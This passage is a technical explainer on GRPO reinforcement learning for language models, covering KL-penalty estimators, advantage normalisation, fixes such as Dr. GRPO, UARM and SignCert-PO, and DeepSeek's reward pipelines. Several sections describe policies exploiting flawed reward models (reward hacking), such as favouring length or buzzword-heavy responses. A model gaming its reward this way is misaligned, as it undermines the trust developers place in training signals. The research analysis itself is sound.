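Shah and colleagues found that the correct gradient also gave better models. They compared $K_1$ in the reward with $K_3$ in the loss at $\beta = 0.05$. For the Qwen model, $K_1$ in the reward gave average relative accuracy gains of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. $K_1$ in the reward also did better when the responses came from an outdated copy of the policy, where none of the combinations has an exactly correct gradient. All of these runs used answer checkers, so the effect may differ with a preference model.

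The KL divergence is an average over the current policy's responses, but the samples come from an outdated copy of the policy. GRPO corrects for this in the reward part of the objective by multiplying by $\rho$, but not in the KL term. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies this omission and derives the weights the KL term needs.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* adopts such a correction and replaces $K_3$ with $\rho K_3$. This helps even at the first gradient step, where $\rho$ equals 1, because $\rho$ still has a gradient. Differentiating the product gives

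$$\nabla_\theta(\rho K_3) = \rho\,\big[(u - 1 - \log u) + (1 - u)\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = -\rho \log u\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.$$

The terms in $u$ cancel, leaving only the logarithm. In the two-token example, the correction adds the missing −0.078 to 0.300 and recovers 0.222.

The *DeepSeek-V3.2* report gives instability as the main reason for the change. Suppose the policy samples a token that has probability 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference policy. Such samples are rare, but a batch of hundreds of thousands of tokens may contain some. Here $u$ is 500, so with $\beta = 0.04$ the original penalty adds $0.04 \times 499 \approx 20$ to the token's weight, about 15 times the largest positive advantage in the worked group. The corrected penalty adds $0.04 \times \log 500 \approx 0.25$. The original $K_3$ penalty is too weak on tokens that the policy has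 made more likely than the reference does, and far too strong on some that it has made much less likely.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a different repair, with the value of $K_3$ but the gradient of $K_2$. When the responses come from the current policy, this gives the same gradient as the DeepSeek correction. When they come from an older policy, the gradient is slightly biased because it lacks the factor $\rho$. Neither repair penalises a token for the divergence of later tokens. Shah and colleagues note that a full correction for older responses would need the product of the ratios over the whole response, which is extremely noisy for long texts.

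*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, says that nearly every GRPO implementation still has the uncorrected $K_3$ in the loss. It recommends putting $K_1$ in the reward until libraries adopt the corrected $K_3$, and reporting which estimator and placement a training run used.

Following this advice puts $\beta$ back in units of the reward model's score, because the group's standard deviation then divides the penalty along with the score. A developer who switches to a reward model with twice the scale would have to double $\beta$ to keep the same balance between score and penalty.

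## What normalisation does to imperfect scores

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives every group the same total weight. In a group of $G$ responses, the squared advantages always add up to $G$, whether the scores differ a lot or hardly at all. This works well if every difference in score reflects a difference in quality, but a learned reward model also makes errors, and GRPO rescales those too.

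### Near-ties

Suppose a reward model scores four responses 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.0071, so the advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the highest-scoring response has only a 50.5% chance of being preferred to the lowest-scoring one. In the earlier worked group, with scores of 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.7, the chance for the highest against the lowest was 82%, but the largest and smallest advantages (+1.29 and −1.47) were about the same size. The small constant that software adds to the standard deviation barely helps, since a constant of 0.0001 would only reduce 1.41 to 1.39.

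In a group of two, the size of the gap between the scores does not affect the advantages. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the scores are equal.

Random errors in near-tied groups add noise that averages out over many prompts, but systematic errors do not average out. Suppose a reward model slightly favours length, so that the longest of four equally good responses scores 0.01 above the mean and the shortest 0.01 below it. This bonus rarely changes the ranking when responses differ in quality, but it determines the ranking when they are equally good, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns it into advantages of +1.41 and −1.41. Training then favours longer responses on every such prompt.

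Dividing by the standard deviation can also be useful. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains that this division gives larger advantages to prompts with consistent scores and smaller ones to prompts with widely spread scores, which makes the gradient less noisy and training more stable. The division also counteracts the slow learning that Razin and colleagues predict for reward models whose scores barely vary. However, it enlarges real differences and errors in those scores by the same factor.

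Near-ties are much less of a problem with verifiable rewards. A checker gives each answer 1 or 0, so if a group's answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the scores have no effect on the update. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is tied with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is 0.8% at $p = 0.5$ and 66% at $p = 0.95$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be tied on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with known solve rates. A variant of GRPO called DAPO discards tied groups and samples more prompts to replace them. A learned reward model almost never gives exactly equal scores, so a group of equally good responses still produces a full-sized update.

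Binary rewards also limit how much dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge a difference. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For a mixed group of eight, this lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division multiplies differences by two to three. With learned scores, the factor has no upper limit, and in the near-tied group above it is 141.

### Outliers

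*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem. A policy wrote four responses to a request for a "brief and practical tip". The reward model gave a score of 8 to a short, useful response and 20 to a long one full of bold text and repeated buzzwords. The score of 20 raised the group's mean to 9, so the good response got an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66. Training on this group would make the good response less likely.

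Pan and colleagues conclude that normalisation can amplify the least trustworthy scores. To check this, we can vary the spurious score and keep the others fixed. The mean of 9 implies that the two remaining responses scored 4 on average, so the table gives each of them exactly 4. (This is why it has +1.68 where Pan and colleagues have +1.66.)

| Spurious score | Good response, GRPO | Spurious response, GRPO | Good response, mean subtracted only | Spurious response, mean subtracted only |
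|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +3 | −1 |
| 12 | +0.30 | +1.51 | +1 | +5 |
| 20 | −0.15 | +1.68 | −1 | +11 |
| 200 | −0.55 | +1.73 | −46 | +146 |

With the division, the spurious response's advantage hardly grows once its score passes 20. This is a general limit. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if one of them is $A_1$, the other $G-1$ must sum to $-A_1$. Their squares add up to the least when they are all equal, in which case the total is $A_1^2/(G-1)$. Since all the squares together add up to $G$,

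$$A_1^2 + \frac{A_1^2}{G-1} \le G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |A_1| \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

However extreme a score is, its advantage cannot exceed 1.73 in a group of four, 2.65 in a group of eight or 7.94 in a group of 64.

The division therefore limits the effect of outliers instead of amplifying it. In the example, the good response gets a negative advantage because the outlier raises the mean, which happens with or without the division. However, when there is an outlier, the division shrinks the differences among the other responses' advantages. In the last row, the good response scored 4 points more than the two mediocre ones, but its advantage is −0.55 and theirs are −0.59.

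It is often right to give a rare response a high advantage. If a checker accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets the maximum advantage of 2.65. A response that a learned reward model wrongly scored far above seven equally scored ones would get the same advantage. An algorithm needs information beyond the scores to treat the two cases differently.

### Dropping the divisions

The best-known change to the normalisation is Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove two divisions from GRPO, arguing that each one biases training.

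When rewards are binary, dividing by their standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy, because the standard deviation is smallest on those questions. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias.

GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token's weight is −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages the tokens of the long answer only a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, the same division reinforces the tokens of short ones more strongly. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO therefore trains a policy to write longer and longer wrong answers. They found the same bias in all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined, although the original PPO objective doesn't have it. Dr.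 GRPO replaces each response's length with a constant, such as the maximum response length.

One experiment compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had started to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented much of this growth and made incorrect answers considerably shorter on the five test benchmarks, without reducing accuracy.

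The effect on accuracy seems to be small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on grade-school maths with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, accuracy was 52.6% in one run of GRPO and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of Dr. GRPO. The two Dr. GRPO runs differ from each other about as much as they differ from the GRPO run.

When a checker supplies the rewards, the difficulty bias can be useful. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO with large groups and binary rewards maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. The slope is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.05$, so a small improvement in $p$ counts more than twice as much on the harder problem. They calculate that, on Big-Math, dividing by the standard deviation raises very easy and very hard problems' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with 6,000 simple artificial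 prompts, GRPO made progress on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled.

The argument is weaker for a learned reward model. With a checker, the extra weight on hard problems goes to rare correct answers, which are well worth learning from. With a learned reward model, it goes to any prompt whose responses have similar scores, and the differences between them may be mostly error. Dr. GRPO removes this extra weight, but it also removes the limit on outliers:

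| Scores | Chance that the top response beats the bottom one | Top response's advantage, GRPO | Top response's advantage, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 | 50.5% | +1.41 | +0.01 |
| 1.2, 0.4, −0.3, 0.7 | 82% | +1.29 | +0.70 |
| 8, 4, 4, 20 | Almost 100% | +1.68 | +11 |

If all three groups were in one batch, Dr. GRPO would give the spurious response 1,100 times the weight of the best near-tied response. So Dr. GRPO is better if a reward model's main fault is noise between similar responses, and GRPO is better if the main fault is an occasional wildly wrong score.

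A compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning normally uses batch-wide normalisation. The compromise would keep GRPO insensitive to the overall scale of the scores without magnifying small differences between nearly tied scores, although an outlier would still dominate its batch.

Other methods also skip the division by the standard deviation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists two, GPG and AAPO, and explains that methods without this division rely on clipping, data filtering or momentum for stability. It also describes a third way to handle length, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Every token in the group then has the same weight before the advantage is applied, so a long bad response no longer gets a smaller penalty per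 token.

### The KL penalty on different prompts

In units of the reward model's score, the KL penalty's coefficient is $\beta s$, where $s$ is the group's standard deviation, so it varies between prompts in the same training run. With $\beta = 0.04$, the coefficient is 0.0003 for the near-tied group and 0.26 for the group with the outlier, which is almost a thousand times larger.

The coefficient also changes during training. Vojnovic and Yun observe that $s$ shrinks as the policy concentrates on a single response. Suppose there are only two possible responses and their scores differ by 1. When the policy gives them equal probability, $s$ is 0.5 and the effective coefficient is 0.02. When it gives one of them a probability of 99%, $s$ is 0.1 and the coefficient is 0.004. The penalty therefore weakens relative to the scores as the policy becomes more certain.

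### What GRPO optimises

Vojnovic and Yun work out what policy this would produce if training continued until the policy stopped changing. The standard RLHF objective would produce a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

GRPO's objective depends on the old policy, because the old policy supplies the rest of each group. Vojnovic and Yun therefore look for a stationary policy, which is one that maximises the objective when the old policy is the same as the new one. Let $\bar A(y)$ be the average advantage of response $y$ when the other responses in its group come from the policy itself. Since these advantages average zero over the policy, their result simplifies to

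$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - \bar A(y)/\beta}$$

for every response that the policy still produces. The denominator must be positive, so $\bar A(y)$ must be less than $\beta$. In other words, the policy keeps changing until no response does better than the average by more than 0.04 standard deviations or so. The shape of the formula comes from GRPO's KL term, which has the gradient of the divergence with its arguments swapped, as Tang and Munos also found.

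The case of two possible responses shows how much the normalisation matters. If the reference policy gives the higher-scoring response probability $p$, then for large groups the stationary policy gives it

$$\frac{1 + 2\beta^2 p + \sqrt{1 + 4\beta^2 p(1-p)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}.$$

The scores do not appear in this formula, so the size of the gap between them makes no difference as long as one response scores higher than the other. The table compares this with the standard solution at $\beta = 0.04$, the default in a popular training library according to Vojnovic and Yun.

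| Reference probability | Score gap | Standard solution | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 62% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 99.3% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 1.6% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 60% | 99.8% |

In the third row, the trained policy almost always writes a response that the reference policy rarely writes and that people would prefer only 50.5% of the time.

Part of the reason is that the reward model gives the same response the same score every time. For groups of two, Vojnovic and Yun also allow the comparison to be random. The result depends on $\beta/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the probability that the better response wins minus the probability that it loses. With fixed scores, $\gamma$ is 1 even for a tiny gap, and the better response's probability under the policy rises from 50% to 98%. If the better response won each comparison only with its Bradley-Terry probability of 50.5%, $\gamma$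 would be 0.01 and its probability under the policy would rise to only 56%.

The analysis ignores clipping, treats each response as a single action and assumes the policy can be adjusted freely for each prompt. Real training also stops long before the policy becomes stationary. The figures are therefore best read as showing the direction in which GRPO moves the policy, and a run with few steps or a low learning rate may end far from them.

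GRPO recovers the standard solution, with a slightly larger $\beta$, if it multiplies the KL term by the probability ratio $\rho$ and stops dividing by the standard deviation. The increase in $\beta$ (14% for groups of eight) arises because the group mean includes each response's own score. Correcting the KL term alone gives $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\bar A(y)/\beta}$, which still contains the normalised advantage. With two responses, large groups and a small enough $\beta$, the higher-scoring response then gets all the probability, even when the scores are nearly tied. DeepSeek-V3.2's version of GRPO makes both changes.

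### Down-weighting uncertain scores

Restoring the standard objective does not make the scores more accurate. Pan and colleagues propose UARM, which estimates how reliable each score is and reduces the advantages computed from unreliable ones.

Their reward model trains on numerical ratings instead of preference pairs. For each response, it predicts several quantiles of the rating. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the rating should fall below 90% of the time. The loss for a quantile $\tau$ is $\tau$ for each point by which the prediction is too low and $1-\tau$ for each point by which it is too high. At $\tau = 0.9$, the penalty per point is nine times as large for predicting too low, so predicting the 90% quantile minimises the expected loss. The score is the predicted median.

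The predicted quantiles divide the rating scale into small intervals, each of which should contain the rating equally often. Because a model can be overconfident, Pan and colleagues calibrate it on a held-out fifth of the training data. For each held-out example, they start from the narrowest possible block and count how many neighbouring intervals they must join before the block includes the true rating. They then choose a number of intervals that is enough for about 90% of the examples, which would be the 900th smallest count if there were 999 examples. The prediction interval for a new response is the narrowest block with this many intervals. If the new response comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the interval contains its true rating with at least 90% probability. This guarantee is an average over responses and needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. Pan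 and colleagues want 90% coverage for each individual response, but this stronger property holds only in the limit of large samples and requires accurate quantiles.

During policy training, the method converts the width $\varphi_i$ of each interval into a noise variance and subtracts the average noise from the group's variance:

$$\sigma_{\text{noise},i}^2 = \Big(\frac{\varphi_i}{1.645}\Big)^2, \qquad \sigma_{\text{signal}}^2 = \max\big(0,\; s^2 - \overline{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\big) + \zeta.$$

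Here $\zeta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and 1.645 is the normal-distribution value for 90% coverage. (A normal error would need half the width in this formula, so it doubles the estimated noise and makes the method more cautious.) The new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_{\text{noise},i}^2 / \sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}.$$

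This works well for near-ties. In the group with scores around 0.50, intervals wider than about 0.012 would imply a noise variance greater than the total variance of the scores. The signal variance would then be close to zero, as would all the advantages. If the noise is the same for every response and less than the group's variance, the formula gives GRPO's usual advantage multiplied by $\sigma_{\text{signal}}/s$, so a group has less influence when noise makes up more of its variance.

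The method reduces an outlier's own advantage but doesn't correct the outlier's effect on the other responses. Take the scores 8, 4, 4 and 20, and suppose the noise variance is 1 for the first three and 100 for the last. The group's variance is 43 and the average noise variance is 25.75, which leaves a signal variance of 17.25. The advantage of the spurious response, which scored 20, falls from +1.68 to +0.39. But the advantage of the good response, which scored 8, goes from −0.15 to −0.23, because the method still subtracts the ordinary mean, which the outlier has raised to 9. A mean that weighted each score by the inverse of its noise variance would be about 5.4, and the good response would then have a positive advantage.

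Pan and colleagues tested the intervals on three datasets of ratings. They took the half of the test examples with the narrowest intervals and measured how much of the variation in those examples' ratings the reward model predicted ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect).

| Dataset | Random half, no intervals | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
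| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The intervals clearly help to identify reliable scores, although several other methods do this nearly as well. Pan and colleagues state in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment compared with GRPO, but their experiments only test rating prediction. They leave tests of policy training to future work, so the new advantage formula is untested. They also acknowledge that the intervals may become less reliable during policy training, because the calibration holds for responses like those in the training data and the policy gradually moves away from them.

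### Advantages whose sign could easily change

Ono and colleagues' method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), uses a different measure of reliability, which needs no ratings or held-out data. The measure is how much the reward model would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's advantage, and with it the direction of the update.

It considers changes only to the reward model's linear head, $r = w \cdot h + b$, and starts from Dr. GRPO's advantage, $A_i = r_i - \bar r$. If $\bar h$ is the mean hidden state of the group, this advantage equals $w \cdot (h_i - \bar h)$. Changing the weights from $w$ to $w + \delta$ therefore changes the advantage by $\delta \cdot (h_i - \bar h)$. The most damaging change of a given size points directly along $h_i - \bar h$, so the smallest change that can reverse the sign has size

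$$\Delta_i = \frac{|A_i|}{\lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert}.$$

A response has a small $\Delta_i$ if its score is close to the group's mean or if its hidden state is unusual for the group. (Dividing by a positive standard deviation never changes a sign, so the same $\Delta_i$ applies to ordinary GRPO.) SignCert-PO then replaces each advantage with the worst value it could take if the weights changed by up to $\varepsilon$:

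$$\tilde A_i = \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_i}\Big) A_i.$$

This moves every advantage towards zero by $\varepsilon \lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert$, and past zero if $\Delta_i$ is less than $\varepsilon$. In each batch, the method sets $\varepsilon$ so that $\Delta_i$ is less than $\varepsilon$ for a chosen fraction of the responses, between 10% and 50% in the experiments. Training then pushes the probabilities of these responses in the opposite direction to the one their scores indicate.

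Suppose that in the group with scores 8, 4, 4 and 20, the first three hidden states are at a distance of 3 from the mean and the last is at a distance of 6. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the results are:

| Score | Original advantage | $\Delta_i$ | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (good) | −1 | 0.33 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −5 | 1.67 | −3.5 |
| 4 | −5 | 1.67 | −3.5 |
| 20 (spurious) | +11 | 1.83 | +8 |

The good response now correctly has a positive advantage. But the spurious response keeps most of its weight, because the sign of a very large advantage is secure unless the hidden state is also very unusual. Ono and colleagues say that their method addresses sign errors, and that a large error in one score can still shift the mean and reverse the signs of other advantages.

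Reversing doubtful signs is a strong step. In the example, a response with an advantage of +1 at the same distance would get −0.5. If the sign is only uncertain, ignoring the response seems more natural than pushing it the other way. Ono and colleagues could have ignored such responses by setting negative weights to zero, but they chose to keep the negative weights.

The experiments used a strong reward model or a GPT model as the gold standard in place of people. This model labelled the preference pairs for training a weaker reward model, then judged how often the trained policy's responses beat reference responses. Each group had eight responses. The table compares SignCert-PO with Dr. GRPO and with the best of three other methods in each setting: an ensemble of reward models, a limit on how far the policy may stray from familiar responses, and a penalty on uncertain scores that needs the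 reward model's training data.

| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | Best of three others | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
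| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. The exception was summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, where the limit on unfamiliar responses did much better. SignCert-PO's lead was large with the smallest models and within the noise with the 3-billion-parameter ones. With a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy, SignCert-PO reached 89.0% and Dr. GRPO 87.3%, each in a single run.

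The largest gain, from 21.0% to 60.0%, mostly reflects a collapse late in the Dr. GRPO runs. At its best point during training, Dr. GRPO reached 55.8%, while SignCert-PO's best was 62.1%. If a developer could tell when to stop training, SignCert-PO's advantage would be about 6 points instead of 39. But the developer would need a better signal than the reward model's score, which kept rising.

In the same runs, the method apparently helped by keeping the policy closer to responses that the weaker reward model could rank. Under Dr. GRPO, that model correctly ranked only 53% of pairs of the policy's current responses, averaged over training. Under SignCert-PO, with $\varepsilon$ set to reverse 40% of the signs, it correctly ranked 63%.

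Most of the benefit seems to come from discounting responses whose scores are close to the group's mean. Ono and colleagues tested a version that ignores hidden states and weights each response only by the size of its advantage. It reached 54.3%, against 60.0% for the full method. They also found that the responses with the lowest weights had much smaller advantages than the others but only slightly more unusual hidden states. This is good evidence that small score differences harm training, even in Dr. GRPO, which doesn't enlarge them.

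SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.001$, the gold score collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO, while at 0.005 and 0.01 SignCert-PO did better. Group size mattered little, with win rates of 54.7%, 60.0% and 57.4% for groups of 4, 8 and 16. The method adds almost no computation, because it uses hidden states that the reward model has already computed.

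SignCert-PO helps most when the reward model has little training data. The main Pythia 1B results used about 116,000 preference pairs. With five times as many, Dr. GRPO reached 63.3% and SignCert-PO between 49.6% and 68.0%, depending on the fraction of signs it reversed. With 2.3 million pairs, where the reward model had begun to overfit, Dr. GRPO reached 64.1% and every setting of SignCert-PO did worse, at 43.0% to 56.1%. These were single runs, but they suggest that SignCert-PO can make results worse and that the fraction needs careful tuning. Ono and colleagues tuned the fraction and the other methods' settings on the evaluation prompts, using the gold model's judgements, which developers would not normally have.

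### Smoothing scores and limiting regret

Li and colleagues also use the reward model's hidden states, but to bring the scores of similar responses closer together before GRPO normalises them. With the Qwen2.5 7B policy, this raised the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 36.3% to 42.9%.

A control run moved every score 30% of the way towards the group's mean, and its win rate was 36.4%. The move should have no effect in GRPO, because it shrinks the standard deviation and the differences from the mean by the same 30%, so the advantages stay the same. A correction to the scores can therefore help GRPO only if it changes their relative spacing. The control's 0.1-point change is noise, which makes the 6.6-point gain from the hidden states more convincing.

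Robust optimisation starts from the assumption that the true rewards may differ from the scores by up to some total amount $\delta$ per prompt. The standard version chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward, which can be too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the difference between the policy's reward and the reward of the best policy for the same true rewards. Take two responses whose scores differ by $g$, with $g$ less than $\delta$. The regret-minimising policy gives the better-scoring one a probability of

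$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{g}{2\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the better-scoring response gets 52% of the probability when the score gap is 0.02 and 90% when it is 0.4. Near-ties therefore stay close to even, whereas GRPO's stationary policy would give the better-scoring response almost all the probability in both cases.

A language model has too many possible responses for this problem to be solved exactly, so the practical algorithm estimates the correction from the sampled group and adds it to the reward as a bonus. In the experiments where the gold reward peaked at 1.27 with GRPO and 1.20 with PPO, this method reached 1.43 and the standard worst-case version reached 0.79.

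## How DeepSeek and others have used the pipeline

DeepSeek first used GRPO with a reward model that judged maths solutions. It later added reward models for preferences, but did not use them on problems that a program could check. In DeepSeek-R1, it used them only in a short final phase of training.

### DeepSeekMath

Like a preference model, the first reward model for GRPO learned from labelled responses, but its labels came from a rule that checked answers. Shao and colleagues trained it from their 7-billion-parameter base model and built its training set using the method from Math-Shepherd, an earlier project that labelled solutions without human annotators.

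DeepSeek then trained the policy on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). The policy generated 64 responses of at most 1,024 tokens to each question, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test, even though the training questions were in English.

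Most of the gain seems to be in consistency. Shao and colleagues sampled several answers per question and measured how often the most common answer was right and how often at least one was right. Training improved the first figure but not the second. They conclude that GRPO made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without adding much to its underlying ability.

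The rule that produced the labels could also have supplied the reward directly. The learned model's advantage is that its scores are graded, so GRPO can reinforce one correct solution more than another. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat a method that samples from the current policy, keeps the correct responses and trains on all of them equally. But GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, while the other method ignores them, so the comparison doesn't show that the learned model was a better source of reward than the rule.

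Shao and colleagues also ran two rounds of the iterative version, retraining the reward model with 10% old data mixed in. Accuracy improved considerably, mostly in the first round. Retraining took little effort because the rule could label any number of new solutions, whereas human preferences would need new comparisons every round.

### DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V2 already used GRPO, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. For V3, DeepSeek chose the source of the reward according to the prompt. A program checked maths answers that had to appear in a fixed format, and a compiler ran test cases on code. When a question had a known answer that could be worded in many ways, a reward model judged whether the response matched it. For creative writing and other prompts with no right answer, the reward model scored the response given only the prompt.

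DeepSeek trained this reward model from V3's supervised checkpoints. The preference data included both the reward and the reasoning that led to it. The report describes including the reasoning as a safeguard against reward hacking but gives no measurement of how well it works.

DeepSeek also used V3 to judge open-ended responses, combining several verdicts by voting. On RewardBench, voting over six verdicts raised V3's average score from 87.0 to 89.6 and its reasoning score from 84.3 to 89.2. However, voting can't remove a bias that all six verdicts share.

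V3 scored higher than its predecessor, V2.5, on two chat benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model compares responses with those of a fixed baseline. The score rose from 76.2 to 85.5 on Arena-Hard and from 50.5 to 70.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0. These gains are weak evidence about V3's reward model, because V3 also has far more parameters than V2.5 (671 billion against 236 billion) and was trained differently throughout.

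### The stages of DeepSeek-R1

Lambert calls DeepSeek-R1 the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model. The project began with R1-Zero, which was trained only with rule-based rewards for correct answers and the required format. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that they avoided learned reward models on reasoning problems because policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would take a lot of computation and complicate the process. DeepSeekMath had instead used rule-based judgments to train a reward model, then used that model's scores to train the policy.

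R1-Zero reached 77.9% on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, up from 15.6% before training. But it mixed languages in its reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek tried to fix these problems in R1 by alternating supervised training with GRPO. The table shows the results after each stage.

| Model | Latest training stage | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Codeforces rating | AIME 2024 |
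|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | Supervised, thousands of examples | 50.1 | 77.0 | 1534 | 59.0% |
| Dev2 | GRPO on reasoning problems, rule-based rewards | 55.8 | 73.2 | 1687 | 74.0% |
| Dev3 | Supervised, about 800,000 examples | 62.1 | 75.6 | 1746 | 78.1% |
| R1 | GRPO with rule-based rewards, later also preference rewards | 87.6 | 92.3 | 2029 | 79.8% |

(Codeforces is a programming competition site whose ratings work like chess ratings.)

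### R1's helpfulness and safety models

Guo and colleagues trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs judged by V3. For each pair, V3 wrote its own answer to the prompt, then compared the two responses with it. It rated one response slightly or significantly better, or rated the two as tied. Guo and colleagues ran this comparison four times per pair, randomising the order of the responses to reduce position bias. They averaged the four results and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1.

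If the five possible verdicts correspond to scores from −2 to 2, this filter is strict. A pair with four verdicts of "slightly better" would average exactly 1 and drop out, but changing one verdict to "significantly better" would raise the average to 1.25 and keep the pair in. The reward model would then learn almost entirely from clear differences, which are less common within a GRPO group.

The researchers also kept chosen and rejected responses comparable in length over the dataset as a whole. This is a sensible precaution with GRPO, but it doesn't remove the judge's other biases, such as favouring headings and lists.

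The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled individually as safe or unsafe. During policy training, each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the corresponding model scored the responses to it. This avoids weighing the two scores against each other on one prompt. If the two models score on different scales, GRPO's normalisation cancels the difference.

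The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. The safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, which is a possible weakness. Both models were trained on texts of at most 8,192 tokens, but the policy could write up to 32,768 in the first reinforcement learning stage, and the second stage kept most of the first stage's settings. The safety model may therefore have had to score responses several times longer than any in its training data.

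There is an inconsistency in how the paper describes the helpfulness model. The formula for its reward takes two responses:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{helpful}} = \mathrm{RM}_{\text{helpful}}(\text{Response}_A, \text{Response}_B).$$

The text, however, describes R1's architecture with an added head that predicts "scalar preference scores", which is the standard design with one score per response. The formula may just refer to training on pairs. If the model needed two responses at a time, a group of 16 would contain 120 pairs, and DeepSeek would have needed a rule for turning comparisons into 16 rewards. The paper's account of the reward model includes no such rule, so the standard design seems more likely.

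DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model has the same architecture as the policy, so it is far larger than most reward models in research experiments. To save memory, DeepSeek's software loads the reward model and the reference policy after the responses are complete, runs them, and moves them out of GPU memory before updating the policy.

### The last 400 steps

The final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, with general prompts and preference rewards introduced only in the last 400. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that the model's reasoning skills were fragile, and the earlier stages had to consolidate them before learned rewards became feasible.

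For a general prompt, the total reward was

$$R = R_{\text{model}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{language}},$$

where $R_{\text{model}}$ is the helpfulness or safety score and $R_{\text{language}}$ is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. For a reasoning problem, the rule-based reward replaced the first two terms.

Adding rewards like this makes the scale of the reward model's scores matter again, even in GRPO, because GRPO normalises the rewards only after they are added. Suppose one response has a helpfulness score of 4.2 and 80% of its reasoning in the right language, while another has a score of 4.0 and all of its reasoning in the right language. Ignoring the format reward, both totals are 5.0, so the language reward cancels the difference in helpfulness. If the reward model's scores were twice as large, the first response's total would be 0.2 higher than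 the second's.

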